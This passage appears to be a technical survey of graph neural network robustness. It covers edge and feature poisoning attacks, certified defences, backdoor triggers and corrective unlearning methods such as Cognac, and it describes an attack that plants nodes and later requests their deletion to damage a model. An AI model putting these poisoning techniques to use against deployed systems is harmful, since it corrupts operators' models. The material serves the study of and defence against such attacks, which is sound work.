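GNNGuard's good results don't contradict the adaptive tests, because Ngo and colleagues did not focus on attacks tailored to each defence. They did run a version of PR-BCD directly against the defended models and found only marginal differences. But to find a defence's weaknesses, Mujkanovic and colleagues often had to replace or switch off parts of it while planning an attack.

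The GCN figures understate the worst case. Chen and colleagues tried every possible single-edge change at each node of Cora and found that adding one edge could change a GCN's prediction for 80% of nodes, while deleting one could change it for only 14%. Part of the gap between 80% and 32% comes from different targets and models, but an attacker who knows the model can also search directly for the best edge.

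The benchmark gives every target the same budget, whereas hubs in the Nettack experiments faced over a hundred changes. With equal budgets, hubs were much harder to attack. In poisoning tests on undefended models, average misclassification rates for the best-connected targets ranged from 5% to 28%, while nodes with few neighbours remained vulnerable. Ngo and colleagues suggest protecting low-degree nodes first rather than defending the whole graph uniformly.

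Single changes harmed undefended models more on the two heterophilous graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, where average misclassification was 34%, compared with 28% on the homophilous graphs. RUNG, a network with a robust aggregation rule, kept misclassification under evasion below 3% on both heterophilous graphs, but poisoning still caused it to misclassify up to 20.5% of targets on Squirrel and 16.4% on Chameleon.

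GNNGuard had a 0% misclassification rate on Chameleon because it removed every edge. The model then no longer uses a node's neighbours, so an attacker who changes links can't affect its predictions. The misclassification rate doesn't include any accuracy lost by ignoring neighbours, because it counts only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack.

On the larger ogbn-arxiv graph, only three attacks and two undefended models finished within the 120-hour limit. The strongest attack, SGA, made a GCN misclassify 37% of the targeted nodes with one edge change and 59% with five. For GraphSAGE, which had been the most resistant undefended model on the small homophilous graphs, the figures were 41% and 71%.

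## Proofs that a prediction cannot be changed

Testing a defence against known attacks shows only that those attacks failed. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed new attacks that weakened most of the defences they tested. A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change under any manipulation within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The $k$-step limit provides a simple certificate that no change to A's score can alter the prediction for E in a two-layer version of the five-node example.

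A certificate can help even if someone has already altered the graph. Suppose an operator certifies a prediction on the graph they received against any change to the features of up to five nodes. If at most five nodes in that graph have false features, the model would have made the same prediction from the true features.

The guarantee leaves out several things:

- It does not show that the prediction is right. A system that labels every account "legitimate" has a certificate for every prediction.
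- It covers only the kinds of change in the budget. A certificate against false features says nothing about false links.
- Most methods can miss safe predictions, so the lack of a certificate does not prove that an attack exists. Only an exact certificate settles the question both ways.
- If the right answer changes within the budget, a certified prediction is bound to be wrong on some of the altered graphs. This is the over-robustness that Gosch and colleagues measured.

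Researchers report both the certified ratio, which is the share of predictions that provably cannot change, and the certified accuracy, which is the share that provably cannot change and are also correct.

### Intercepting false messages

In Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, the attacker controls a few nodes at prediction time and can give them any features at all. The defence makes it unlikely that their messages reach the target node:

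1. Delete each link with probability $p_d$.
2. Hide each node's features with probability $p_a$, by replacing them with a fixed vector that is the same for every hidden node.
3. Run an ordinary GNN on the resulting graph and count its prediction for the target as one vote.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and return the class with the most votes.

If no false message reaches the target in a given round, the vote is the same as it would have been with the true features. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that at least one false message arrives. The attacker can then change at most a share $\Delta$ of the votes. In the worst case, the leading class loses all of these votes and the runner-up gains them, so the result is safe if their vote shares, $p_1$ and $p_2$, satisfy

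$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\Delta$$

For a single bad node $w$ other than the target, Scholten and colleagues calculate

$$\Delta_w = \left[1 - \prod_{q} \left(1 - (1-p_d)^{|q|}\right)\right](1 - p_a)$$

Here $q$ runs over the paths from $w$ to the target that have at most $k$ links and visit no node twice, and $|q|$ is the number of links in the path. A path is open only if all its links survive. The square brackets contain the probability that at least one path is open, and the last factor is the probability that $w$'s features are visible. The formula is exact for one or two layers. In deeper networks, paths can share links, so the formula gives an upper bound.

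In the five-node example, suppose A is the bad node, the network has two layers, $p_d$ is 0.3 and $p_a$ is 0.7. In every vote, the leading class is ahead by 0.55.

| Target | Calculation | $\Delta$ | Gap needed | Safe with a gap of 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | No |
| B | 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | Yes |
| C | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.147 | 0.294 | Yes |
| D | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.147 | 0.294 | Yes |
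| E | no path | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Deleting links does not protect A's own prediction, because A's features reach A without crossing a link. C and D are safer than B because a false message must cross two links to reach them.

### When nobody knows which node is bad

An operator rarely knows which record is false, so the full certificate uses the largest $\Delta$ that any choice of bad nodes could produce. For one bad node, the worst choice is always the target itself. In the example, this gives $\Delta$ = 0.30 for every target, so a gap of 0.55 is too small to certify any of the five predictions.

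The result improves if the operator can guarantee that the target's own record is correct. The bad node that could affect B most is then C or D, since each can reach B both directly and through the other. The formula gives a limit on $\Delta$ of (1 − 0.3 × 0.51) × 0.3, or 0.254, so the gap must exceed 0.508. All five predictions pass this test. But if both C and D are bad, the limit rises to 1 − (1 − 0.254)², or 0.44, and B would need a gap of about 0.89.

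The gap between two vote shares can't exceed 1, so a certificate is impossible once $\Delta$ reaches 0.5. If the defence only hides nodes and deletes no links, then $\Delta = 1 - p_a^r$ for $r$ bad nodes, and a certificate requires

$$p_a > 0.5^{1/r}$$

To prove that one bad node cannot change a prediction, the defence must hide more than half of the nodes. The share rises to 71% for two bad nodes, 87% for five and 93% for ten. If the defence also deletes links, it can hide fewer nodes when the bad nodes are not the target, especially when they are far from it.

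GNNs can remain accurate when much of the graph is missing. On Cora-ML, a GAT was 79% accurate when the defence deleted 31% of links and hid the features of 79.4% of nodes. However, this version also gave the model the target's unhidden features through a separate connection, which helps accuracy but removes the guarantee against false data in those features. Scholten and colleagues added the test nodes only after training, which avoids the memorisation problem in earlier robustness tests.

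The certified ratio was higher when the bad nodes were farther from the target. Removing about 8% of the links before making predictions also raised the ratio, because it left fewer paths for false messages. Accuracy was 80% with these links removed. This guarantee holds only if the attacker acts after the links are removed. GATs had a better trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness than GCNs, perhaps because GCNs divide by degree, which works poorly with random deletions.

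The operator has to estimate the vote shares by sampling. Scholten and colleagues used 3,000 random graphs for each certificate and allowed for sampling error, so that each guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99%. If the top two classes are too close to separate, the system gives no prediction. In one comparison on Cora-ML, 2,000 samples were enough and took 17 seconds. An earlier certificate based on random sampling took up to 25 minutes and could not cover an attacker who rewrites all of a node's features.

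The method does not protect against unknown new links, because each one can open new paths to the target. This gap is serious because one added link is often enough to change a GCN's prediction, as Chen and colleagues found. New accounts cause a similar problem, because hiding an account's features doesn't remove it from the graph, so only deleting its links helps. If someone attaches a new account directly to B in the example, its link survives 70% of the time, so no vote gap is large enough to certify B. Certifying B against this one account would require deleting more than half of all links in every round.

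### One attack on many predictions

Certifying each prediction separately overstates how many predictions one attack can change, because the attacker must use the same altered graph against all of them. The collective certificate of Schuchardt and colleagues corrects this.

It starts from an ordinary certificate for each prediction. Let $p_n$ be the smallest number of feature changes at which the certificate for node $n$ fails. Changes outside $n$'s receptive field, $R(n)$, cannot affect its prediction, so they do not count towards $p_n$. If the attacker makes $b_u$ changes at node $u$ and at most $r$ in total, the largest number of predictions that can lose their certificates is

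$$\max_{b,\,t} \sum_n t_n \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_{u \in R(n)} b_u \ge p_n t_n \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_u b_u \le r$$

Here $t_n$ is 1 if prediction $n$ loses its certificate and 0 otherwise. All the other predictions are safe at the same time.

If every certificate in the one-layer version of the five-node example fails after two changes in the node's receptive field, separate certificates guarantee none of the predictions against an attacker who can make two changes. But two changes at B leave E's receptive field untouched, two at D leave A's untouched, and one at each puts only one change in A's receptive field and one in E's. At least one prediction therefore survives any such attack, although the operator can't tell in advance which one. The attacker needs four changes to threaten all five predictions.

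Finding the best whole-number solution takes too long on large graphs. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore allow fractions, such as half a change at a node, which turns the problem into a linear program that is quick to solve. Allowing fractions can only help the attacker, so the guarantee remains valid but may be weaker.

The rise from 7 to 351 certified feature changes on CiteSeer, mentioned earlier, is for deleted features. Both figures are averages over a range of budgets, with each budget weighted by the share of predictions still certified at it, so the higher figure does not mean that all predictions survive any 351 deletions. For added features, with a different underlying certificate, the average rose from 17 to 971. Each calculation took less than a second on CiteSeer. On PubMed, the calculation for deleted features took about five and a half minutes.

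The gain comes from separate receptive fields. It disappears if an attacker can add links, because added links can bring any node into any receptive field of a two-layer network. Schuchardt and colleagues argue that added links are less relevant in practice, but this is hard to accept for a payment or social network, where anyone can create a link by sending money or following an account.

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applies the collective approach to injected nodes, which bring new links with them. The optimization problem is harder to solve because it contains products of unknowns, but the paper also relaxes it into a linear program. On CiteSeer, with injected nodes amounting to 5% of the graph, the collective certificate covered 81.2% of the target nodes, compared with 0.0% for separate certificates. Solving the program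 took less than a minute.

### Splitting the graph and taking a vote

Two methods from 2025 cover any mixture of false features, false links and injected nodes. Their guarantees are deterministic, meaning they do not depend on random sampling.

Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, protect predictions against changes made after training. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an identifier into a number, assigns every link to one of $S$ subgraphs. Each subgraph keeps all the nodes and their features but only its own share of the links. The GNN predicts the target's class once in each subgraph, and the class with the most votes wins. If the top two classes have $n_a$ and $n_b$ votes, the result can withstand

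$$P = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - \tau}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changed votes, where $\tau$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. With 45 votes against 5 and a tie rule that favours the leader, 20 votes can change without affecting the outcome.

Adding or deleting one link changes one subgraph, and so at most one vote. But a false record with 300 links could change 300 votes, because its links may be spread over 300 subgraphs. Li and Wang therefore offer another way to split the graph, which treats each link as two one-way links and puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same subgraph. A manipulated or injected node can then send messages in only one subgraph, so it changes at most one vote, no matter how many links it has.

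Li and Wang report certified accuracy of about 70% on node classification with 200 changes. To withstand 200 changed votes, the system needs at least 400 subgraphs. With 400, a node with ten links has neighbours in at most ten subgraphs, and in the other 390 its predicted class depends only on its own features. Much of the robustness therefore comes from ignoring the neighbours. Changes elsewhere in the graph at prediction time cannot affect a plain classifier that uses only each node's own features, so the voting system is useful only if it is more accurate than that classifier. Neither system can protect a target whose own features are false, because those features appear in every subgraph.

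*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to poisoning. Its system, PGNNCert, trains a separate GNN on each subgraph, so a change that affects one subgraph alters the weights of only one model. With the default of 50 subgraphs, even a unanimous vote can withstand at most 25 altered models, which matches the largest budget the paper reports for node classification.

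When the split is by node, a false link between two existing nodes can alter two models, one for each direction, so the budget of 25 covers only 12 such links. The table compares the percentage accuracy of an ordinary GCN and a vote among 50 GCNs.

| Dataset | Ordinary GCN | Vote, split by link | Vote, split by node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73 | 68 | 68 |
| CiteSeer | 66 | 67 | 67 |
| PubMed | 86 | 83 | 85 |
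| Amazon Computers | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The system loses little accuracy, but it requires training 50 models instead of one, which can be done in parallel. Again, the vote makes little use of links. A Cora-ML node has 5.6 links on average, so a typical node has no neighbours in about 44 of the 50 subgraphs. Li and colleagues compare their system with undefended GNNs and other certified defences, but not with a classifier that ignores links.

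The guarantee does not cover injected or deleted nodes that have training labels. It also seems to fail if a labelled node's features are false, although the published theorem makes no exception for this case. These features affect the node's training error in all 50 subgraphs, so falsifying them for one node could alter every model. The guarantee does not cover false labels either, because all 50 models train on the same labels.

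### Proofs about training itself

A voting certificate counts a model as lost as soon as anything in its training data changes, even if the change is tiny. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, instead calculate how far a limited change in the training features can move a prediction. They were the first to certify GNNs against this kind of poisoning. Their method, QPCert, relies on the neural tangent kernel, a table with one number for each pair of nodes:

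$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\langle \nabla_\theta f_i,\, \nabla_\theta f_j \rangle\right]$$

$Q_{ij}$ measures how much a small training step on node $j$ moves the output for node $i$, averaged over random starting weights. For a network with infinitely wide layers, this table and the labels determine the result of training. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a suitable training loss, the trained network gives target $t$ the class

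$$\text{sign}\left(\sum_i y_i\, \alpha_i\, Q_{ti}\right)$$

The sum runs over the labelled nodes. Each weight $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, and together the weights solve a standard optimisation problem, that of a support vector machine. This makes it possible to reason about every permitted training set without actually training on each one:

1. For each pair of nodes, calculate the lowest and highest values that $Q_{ij}$ can take if the attacker changes features within the budget.
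2. Replace the training process with a set of conditions that the weights $\alpha_i$ satisfy only when training has finished.
3. Search for the permitted values that push the target's output furthest towards the other class.

If the output keeps its original sign throughout the search, no attack within the budget can change the prediction. The search also includes combinations of $Q$ values that no real features could produce, so QPCert can fail to certify some safe predictions, but it never certifies an unsafe one. Its results are close to the true limit for small feature changes and further from it for large ones. QPCert can also cover backdoor attacks if the attacker is allowed to change the target's features as well.

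Gosch and colleagues compared GNNs with a plain network that uses only each node's own features. All the GNNs had higher certified accuracy than the plain network when the attacker could slightly change the features of every labelled node. Nearly all of them also had higher certified accuracy when the attacker could make small changes to a tenth of the unlabelled nodes in a two-class version of Cora-ML. The plain network is immune to this second attack because it doesn't use unlabelled nodes in training, but the GNNs' higher accuracy outweighed their vulnerability.

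One set of experiments used artificial graphs from the contextual stochastic block model and let the attacker alter some of the unlabelled nodes. On denser graphs, a GCN had higher certified accuracy against small feature changes but much lower certified accuracy against large ones, probably because extra neighbours dilute small errors but also expose each node to more manipulated nodes. GIN and GraphSAGE had the lowest certified accuracy of the GNNs. In these experiments, both added up neighbours' vectors without dividing by the number of neighbours, which removes the dilution. But some of the differences between models may arise because the certificate is looser for some of them.

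For a real network, the result holds only approximately. The difference between a network of width $w$ and the infinitely wide one shrinks, with high probability, at least as fast as $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$. Increasing the width from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduces this expression only about 16-fold. The search also gets harder with every labelled node, because each one adds two yes-or-no variables. The two-class version of Cora-ML had 20 labelled nodes, and the full version had 20 per class.

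### How many wrong labels a prediction can survive

False labels are easier to analyse in this way because they leave $Q$ unchanged. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) therefore needs no approximation of the attacker's options, and its certificate is exact for infinitely wide networks. The certificate covers single predictions, and a collective version covers all test predictions at once.

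The table shows collective certified ratios in percent for the two-class version of Cora-ML and for artificial graphs with 200 nodes. Each graph has 20 labelled nodes, so changing 5% of the labels means changing one label. SGC is a GCN without ReLUs.

| Graph and model | 1 wrong label | 2 wrong labels | 3 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 |
| Cora-ML, SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
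| Cora-ML, own features only | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| Artificial graphs, GCN | 85.7 | 67.0 | 48.0 |
| Artificial graphs, SGC | 93.5 | 88.9 | 82.3 |
| Artificial graphs, own features only | 76.1 | 50.7 | 43.8 |

Falsifying two well-chosen labels out of 20 can change almost half of the GCN's predictions on Cora-ML. These are worst cases, and random errors would usually do less harm. The model that ignores links is the most vulnerable in both groups, probably because it has no data from neighbours to offset a misleading label. On artificial graphs, certified ratios rose with density and homophily, except against strong attackers. No architecture was the most robust on every dataset.

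Separate and collective certificates also differ widely when labels are wrong. With four wrong labels on Cora-ML, separate certificates could not guarantee any of the predictions, but the collective certificate showed that any one attack would leave more than 40% of them unchanged.

On Cora-ML, the collective ratio then stays almost level as the share of wrong labels rises from 15% to 30%. Sabanayagam and colleagues found that denser graphs can produce such a plateau, but they could not fully explain it. One possible explanation is that a few wrong labels are enough to make the model put nearly every node in the same class. With two classes of similar size, this would change about half of the predictions. Changing the other half too would take far more wrong labels, because the model would have to reverse the two classes.

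The exact method works on graphs up to about the size of Cora-ML or CiteSeer, with at most a few hundred labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the calculation time no longer grows exponentially. It also combines the certificate with voting, by dividing the labels among several models so that each label affects only one.

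Earlier voting certificates assumed that a single false label could change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many false labels are needed to change each vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and ties go to the leading class. An attacker has to change four votes to change the prediction, so the older method certifies it against up to three false labels. If each vote takes at least five false labels to change, the new method certifies the prediction against up to 19.

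On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ten models with this extra information withstood up to 26.5% more false labels (in the median) than 1,000 models without it. The approach should also work for graphs, because standard GNN training uses each label only to compute the error at its own node. Each model could therefore use the whole graph while training on only a share of the labels.

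## Repairing a model after bad nodes are found

Operators often discover bad data only after they have trained a model on it. Deleting a bad node from the graph stops its messages but leaves the trained weights unchanged. In the earlier training example, correcting A's score left the weight at 1/3, so the system still flagged nobody.

A method called UtU (short for "unlink to unlearn") only removes the known bad links when the model makes predictions. Kolipaka and colleagues tested it on models trained with swapped labels or false links. Accuracy on the attacked classes did not recover, even when UtU had the complete list of bad data.

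### Why retraining can fail

Retraining from scratch without the bad nodes works if the operator has found all of them. Otherwise, the new model still learns from the bad nodes that remain. Suppose 100 training nodes have almost identical data and 70 of them have the same wrong label. If the operator finds and deletes half of the mislabelled nodes, 35 wrong labels remain against 30 correct ones, so the retrained model still predicts the wrong label. To fix this, the operator would have to find more than 40 of the 70.

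Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured this effect on photographs. They added a small white patch to 1% of the training images and gave all of these images the same label. Retraining did not help when they removed fewer than 80% of the altered images. The remaining altered images still linked the patch to the false label, and there were no correctly labelled images with the patch to weaken that link.

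When the researchers instead swapped labels between two classes (the interclass confusion test), retraining helped more as they removed more of the false labels. In this test, the correctly labelled images of the same two classes provide evidence against the false labels.

Training the old model further on the remaining data has the same weakness, because each extra step also fits the model to the undetected bad nodes.

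### Corrective unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing the effect of particular training data from a trained model, usually without full retraining. Most research on it is about privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. A deletion request specifies exactly what to delete, so retraining without that data gives the ideal result, and the only problem is the amount of computation required.

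Goel and colleagues defined corrective unlearning for operators who have found only some of the bad data and want to undo the effect of all of it. If $S_m$ is the set of all bad training data and $S_f$ is the part the operator has found, the known fraction is

$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

Researchers know $\alpha$ in their experiments because they planted the bad data themselves. They measure two accuracies on test data with correct labels:

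- Affected accuracy covers the test nodes that the bad data harm, such as those in two classes with swapped labels.
- Remaining accuracy covers all other test nodes.

A good method raises affected accuracy even when $\alpha$ is small, without lowering remaining accuracy much. Deleting correct but private data usually makes a model slightly worse, but deleting false data should make it better.

None of the methods that Goel and colleagues tested could handle both the patch and the swapped labels. One of them, Selective Synaptic Dampening, shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known bad data than to the rest. It removed the effect of the patch with only 10% of the altered images identified, but it didn't reduce the effect of the swapped labels. It also lowered accuracy on unaffected images in one dataset by about nine percentage points. The researchers found that a few weights were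 unusually important for the patch, while the effect of the swapped labels was spread over many weights.

### Finding the first bad nodes

The known bad nodes need to be representative of the ones still hidden. Goel and colleagues suggest carefully checking a random sample of the training data, since a random 5% of the nodes should contain about 5% of the bad ones. In Kolipaka and colleagues' label-swapping experiment on Cora, about 222 of the 1,491 training nodes had false labels, so a 5% sample would mean checking about 75 nodes to find about 11 false labels. On ogbn-arxiv, it would mean checking about 4,500 papers to find about 140.

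A label-error detector such as GraphCleaner can narrow the search for mislabeled nodes, but a person still has to check the nodes it flags. Goel and colleagues did not study what happens when the data identified as bad includes correct data by mistake. A detector also tends to find obvious errors first, and these may not resemble the ones it misses.

Influence estimates start from a prediction that is known to be wrong and look for the training data responsible. If the training loss is a sum over the labelled nodes, removing the error term $\ell_j$ for node $j$ changes the trained weights by approximately

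$$\theta_{-j} - \theta^* \approx H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_j(\theta^*)$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss.

Suppose every score in the one-layer five-node example is 1. B and D have the correct label, 1 for "fraudulent", but C has the false label 0. Training gives a weight of 2/3, so every output is 2/3 and the system flags nobody. An investigator then confirms that E is fraudulent and asks which label kept E's output so low. With $H = 3$, the formula points to C's label, because removing it would raise the weight by an estimated 2/9, while removing B's or D's would lower it by an estimated 1/9.

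The estimate identifies the right node but underestimates the correction. It predicts a new weight of 0.89, just below the threshold of 0.9, but retraining without C's label gives a weight of 1 and flags all five accounts.

Deleting a node also changes the information its neighbours receive, so a good estimate of the deletion's effect must include the resulting changes in the neighbours' errors. GIF, one of the methods Kolipaka and colleagues tested, includes these changes and uses the estimate to adjust the model's weights directly.

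### How Cognac works

Kolipaka and colleagues presented Cognac, a method for corrective unlearning on graphs, at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. Cognac starts from the trained model, the graph and the known bad nodes. If the bad data are false links, it treats the nodes at both ends of each known false link as the bad nodes.

1. Invert the features of the known bad nodes by replacing each value $x$ with $1 - x$, and run the model on both the original and the inverted features. Select the small percentage of nodes whose outputs change most.
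2. Adjust the weights to move these nodes' vectors away from those of the bad nodes and towards those of their other neighbours.
3. Adjust the weights to increase the error on the known bad labels, alternating with ordinary training on the remaining data.
4. Keep alternating between the second and third steps.

In the two-layer five-node example, suppose A is the known bad node and its score is 1. Inverting the score to 0 changes B's output by 0.19, C's by 0.08 and D's by 0.06, and leaves E's unchanged, so B is the first neighbour to repair. The exact choice seems to matter little, since choosing nodes at random within the model's reach lowered affected accuracy by only about 5%.

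The second step minimises the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(z_v^\top z_p) - \log \sigma(-z_v^\top z_n)$$

Here $z_v$ is the vector of an affected node, $z_p$ is the vector of one of its other neighbours, and $z_n$ is the vector of a known bad node. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The product $z_v^\top z_p$ is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions, so the loss is low when the affected node's vector is similar to its other neighbours' vectors and different from the bad node's. If $z_v^\top z_p$ and $z_v^\top z_n$ are both 1, the first term of the loss is 0.31 and the second is 1.31, so training mainly moves the affected node's vector away from the bad node's. In the example, B's vector would move away from A's and towards those of C and D.

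Kolipaka and colleagues also offer a proof that this step always separates the vectors further, but the proof assumes that the loss is a convex function of the weights, which is generally false for neural networks. Their measurements on Cora are better evidence, because the separation did grow during training.

The third step uses gradient ascent, the reverse of ordinary training, to move the model away from a wrong label. If there are only two classes, this also moves the model towards the right label, but with seven classes, any of the other six could be right.

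Too much gradient ascent on the identified bad nodes would also destroy useful knowledge, so Cognac balances it with gradient descent on the remaining data. These data still include the undetected bad nodes, so too much descent would reinforce what the model learned from them. Cognac uses separate optimisers and learning rates for ascent and descent, usually with a lower rate for ascent.

### Comparison with other methods

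Kolipaka and colleagues compared Cognac with UtU, GIF and three other methods on ten datasets:

- GNNDelete leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an extra operation after each layer to make predictions for the deleted data random.
- MEGU finds the nodes that the deleted data influence most and removes that influence while trying to preserve the model's other predictions.
- SCRUB, designed for independent records, trains the model to disagree with its original version on the bad data and agree with it on the rest.

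The researchers either deleted the known bad nodes or kept them and their links in the graph while unlearning their features and labels. They also retrained models without the known bad data and trained an "oracle" on the full dataset with every error corrected. The table shows affected accuracy in percent on Cora after a label swap.

| Method | 25% known, deleted | 25% known, kept | All known, deleted | All known, kept |
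|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GNNDelete | 50.2 | 35.2 | 30.2 | 21.9 |
| MEGU | 33.4 | 40.8 | 32.1 | 41.2 |
| SCRUB | 60.7 | 45.7 | 29.0 | 41.1 |
| Cognac | 67.8 | 64.8 | 69.3 | 77.2 |
| Oracle | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 |

Across most datasets and attacks, the older methods failed to restore affected accuracy even when all the bad data was known. Kolipaka and colleagues suggest that MEGU and SCRUB do badly because they keep predictions on the remaining data close to those of the poisoned model, which preserves its mistakes. Continuing to train the poisoned model on the remaining data worked better than most of the methods designed for graphs.

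With only 5% of the bad data known, Cognac recovered most of the lost affected accuracy and did better than retraining, by more than 10% on ogbn-arxiv. It did not always outperform other methods, however. On Cora, with 5% known, SCRUB did about as well as Cognac when the model was a GAT instead of a GCN.

Deleting more bad nodes can also make a repair worse. SCRUB's affected accuracy was 60.7% when a quarter of the bad nodes were known, but 29.0% when all of them were. Kolipaka and colleagues suggest that deletion also removes correct links and gives the neighbours inputs unlike those used in training. With all the bad nodes known, keeping them in the graph raised Cognac's result from 69.3% to 77.2%. An operator who finds a false label on an otherwise correct record should therefore consider removing only the label.

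Cognac also worked against the feature trigger described earlier. Its affected accuracy was 91.1% on Photos, 78.2% on Cora and 93.6% on CS. Retraining did about as well as Cognac on Photos and CS, but 31 points worse on Cora.

### What the repair costs

Kolipaka and colleagues tested Cognac's separation step and ascent-descent step individually to see what each contributes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

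| Model | CS, affected | CS, remaining | Cora, affected | Cora, remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 44.3 | 89.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Separation only | 47.2 | 89.8 | 42.1 | 60.5 |
| Ascent and descent only | 67.2 | 86.6 | 59.9 | 61.3 |
| Cognac | 79.3 | 82.3 | 75.5 | 56.6 |
| Oracle | 90.1 | 90.0 | 71.1 | 60.7 |

On CS, Cognac closed about three quarters of the gap to the oracle on the two classes affected by the attack, but lost 7.5 points of accuracy on the other 13. If all classes were the same size, overall accuracy would fall from 83.7% for the poisoned model to 81.9% for the repaired one.

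Another table in the same paper shows smaller losses. Averaged over different known fractions, Cognac reduced accuracy on the remaining classes of CS by 0.4 points after label swaps and by 1.4 points after false links. On Cora, the losses were 2.9 and 4.5 points. If losses were as small as those on CS and the gain on the affected classes stayed the same, overall accuracy would rise. The paper does not give the known fraction for its test of separate steps, so it is unclear how typical the 7.5-point loss in that test is.

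The same trade-off may explain why Cognac can beat the oracle on the affected classes despite having less information. On Cora, Cognac scored 4.4 points higher than the oracle on those classes but 4.1 points lower on the others. A model can produce this pattern by predicting the affected classes more often.

The reported results may also be better than an operator could achieve, because of how Kolipaka and colleagues tuned the methods. For each combination of method, dataset, attack and known fraction, they tried 100 settings and chose the one with the best average of the two accuracies on a validation set. To do this, an operator would need to know which classes the attack affected and have correct labels for the validation nodes. Cora's validation set has about 500 nodes, and someone with that many correct labels could train on them instead, as Lingam and colleagues argued about label-poisoning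 tests.

The competing unlearning methods had the same advantage, so the comparison is still informative. Goel and colleagues propose a way to choose settings that does not require correct labels for the bad examples. It combines overall validation accuracy with the share of known bad examples whose predicted class changes.

Cognac also relies on homophily, because it moves affected nodes towards their neighbours. A fraudster who trades mainly with honest shops could look more honest after the repair. Kolipaka and colleagues tested mostly homophilous graphs and left heterophilous ones to future work. Cognac's feature inversion makes most sense when each feature is 0 or 1, and less sense when features are averages of word vectors.

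The attacks were limited to label swaps, false links between two classes and a simple feature trigger. None was designed to defeat Cognac, and attacks tailored to a particular defence have often been much more successful.

### An independent test and later methods

*Is Graph Unlearning Ready for Practice?* (Jain, Kalvani and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearning methods, including Cognac. The researchers removed correct data, such as a random 10% of the nodes, and compared each result with a retrained model. The table shows the total time in seconds. ETR is a newer method that weakens the deleted nodes' effect on the weights, then corrects the weights to preserve accuracy on the remaining nodes.

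| Graph | Retraining | GIF | ETR | Cognac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.65 | 2.16 |
| Photos | 0.90 | 0.37 | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| Roman-Empire | 1.77 | 0.63 | 2.68 | 1.23 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 9.90 | 4.79 | 10.81 | 30.48 |
| Reddit | 96.73 | out of memory | 54.86 | 197.43 |

Cognac was slower than retraining on six of the seven graphs in the study, but Kolipaka and colleagues report that it is eight times more efficient than retraining. They stopped every unlearning method after at most a quarter of the original training time, so the two set-ups must have differed.

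The benchmark may also understate how long retraining takes. Its retrained GCN reached only 60% accuracy on ogbn-arxiv, compared with 71.7% in the Open Graph Benchmark, so it may not have finished training. Cognac reached 68% in the same test, perhaps because its descent steps continued the training.

Retraining took less than two minutes even on Reddit, so speed is not a strong reason to use Cognac on graphs of this size. The better reason is that Cognac can work when the operator has found only a few of the bad nodes, which Jain and colleagues did not test. They rate Cognac as only partly satisfactory at preserving the model's usefulness, but they judge this mainly by how closely the repaired model matches a retrained one. If undetected bad nodes remain in the data, a well-repaired model should differ from a retrained one.

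Later work on graphs has mostly kept retraining as the target. *CUNO* (2026), which studies deleting many nodes at once, uses retraining on the remaining data as its upper bound. *Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction* (2025), however, tests its method on false labels. It changes the labels of some training nodes to the next class and reports that unlearning these nodes improved predictions.

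For independent records, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, propose RELOAD and claim that it can repair a model when only 10% of the corrupted data has been identified. RELOAD stores the gradient of the total loss from the end of training, then subtracts the gradient for the remaining data. This gives the gradient for the removed data without needing the removed records. RELOAD takes one ascent step with that gradient, resets the weights most closely tied to the removed data, and trains the model again on the remaining data.

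The subtraction would not separate the removed data as cleanly on a graph, because deleting a node also changes its neighbours' errors, and the difference would include those changes.

### How unlearning can cause harm

An attacker can also use the repair process to damage a model. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an attacker who adds a few nodes to a graph before training and later asks the operator to delete them. The model works almost normally until the deletion, when an approximate unlearning method changes its weights and makes many other predictions wrong. Privacy laws can make such requests hard to refuse.

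The attacker plans the attack by training a substitute model and simulating the unlearning on it. This requires the original training graph, but not access to the real model or knowledge of the operator's exact unlearning method. In the reported experiments, the attack caused large losses of accuracy across several datasets and unlearning methods.

The damage occurs because approximate unlearning does not produce the same model as retraining. Fully retraining without the added nodes avoids this attack because those nodes never influence the new model. In corrective unlearning, the operator chooses what to remove, but an attacker could in principle plant conspicuous errors for the operator to find and remove.

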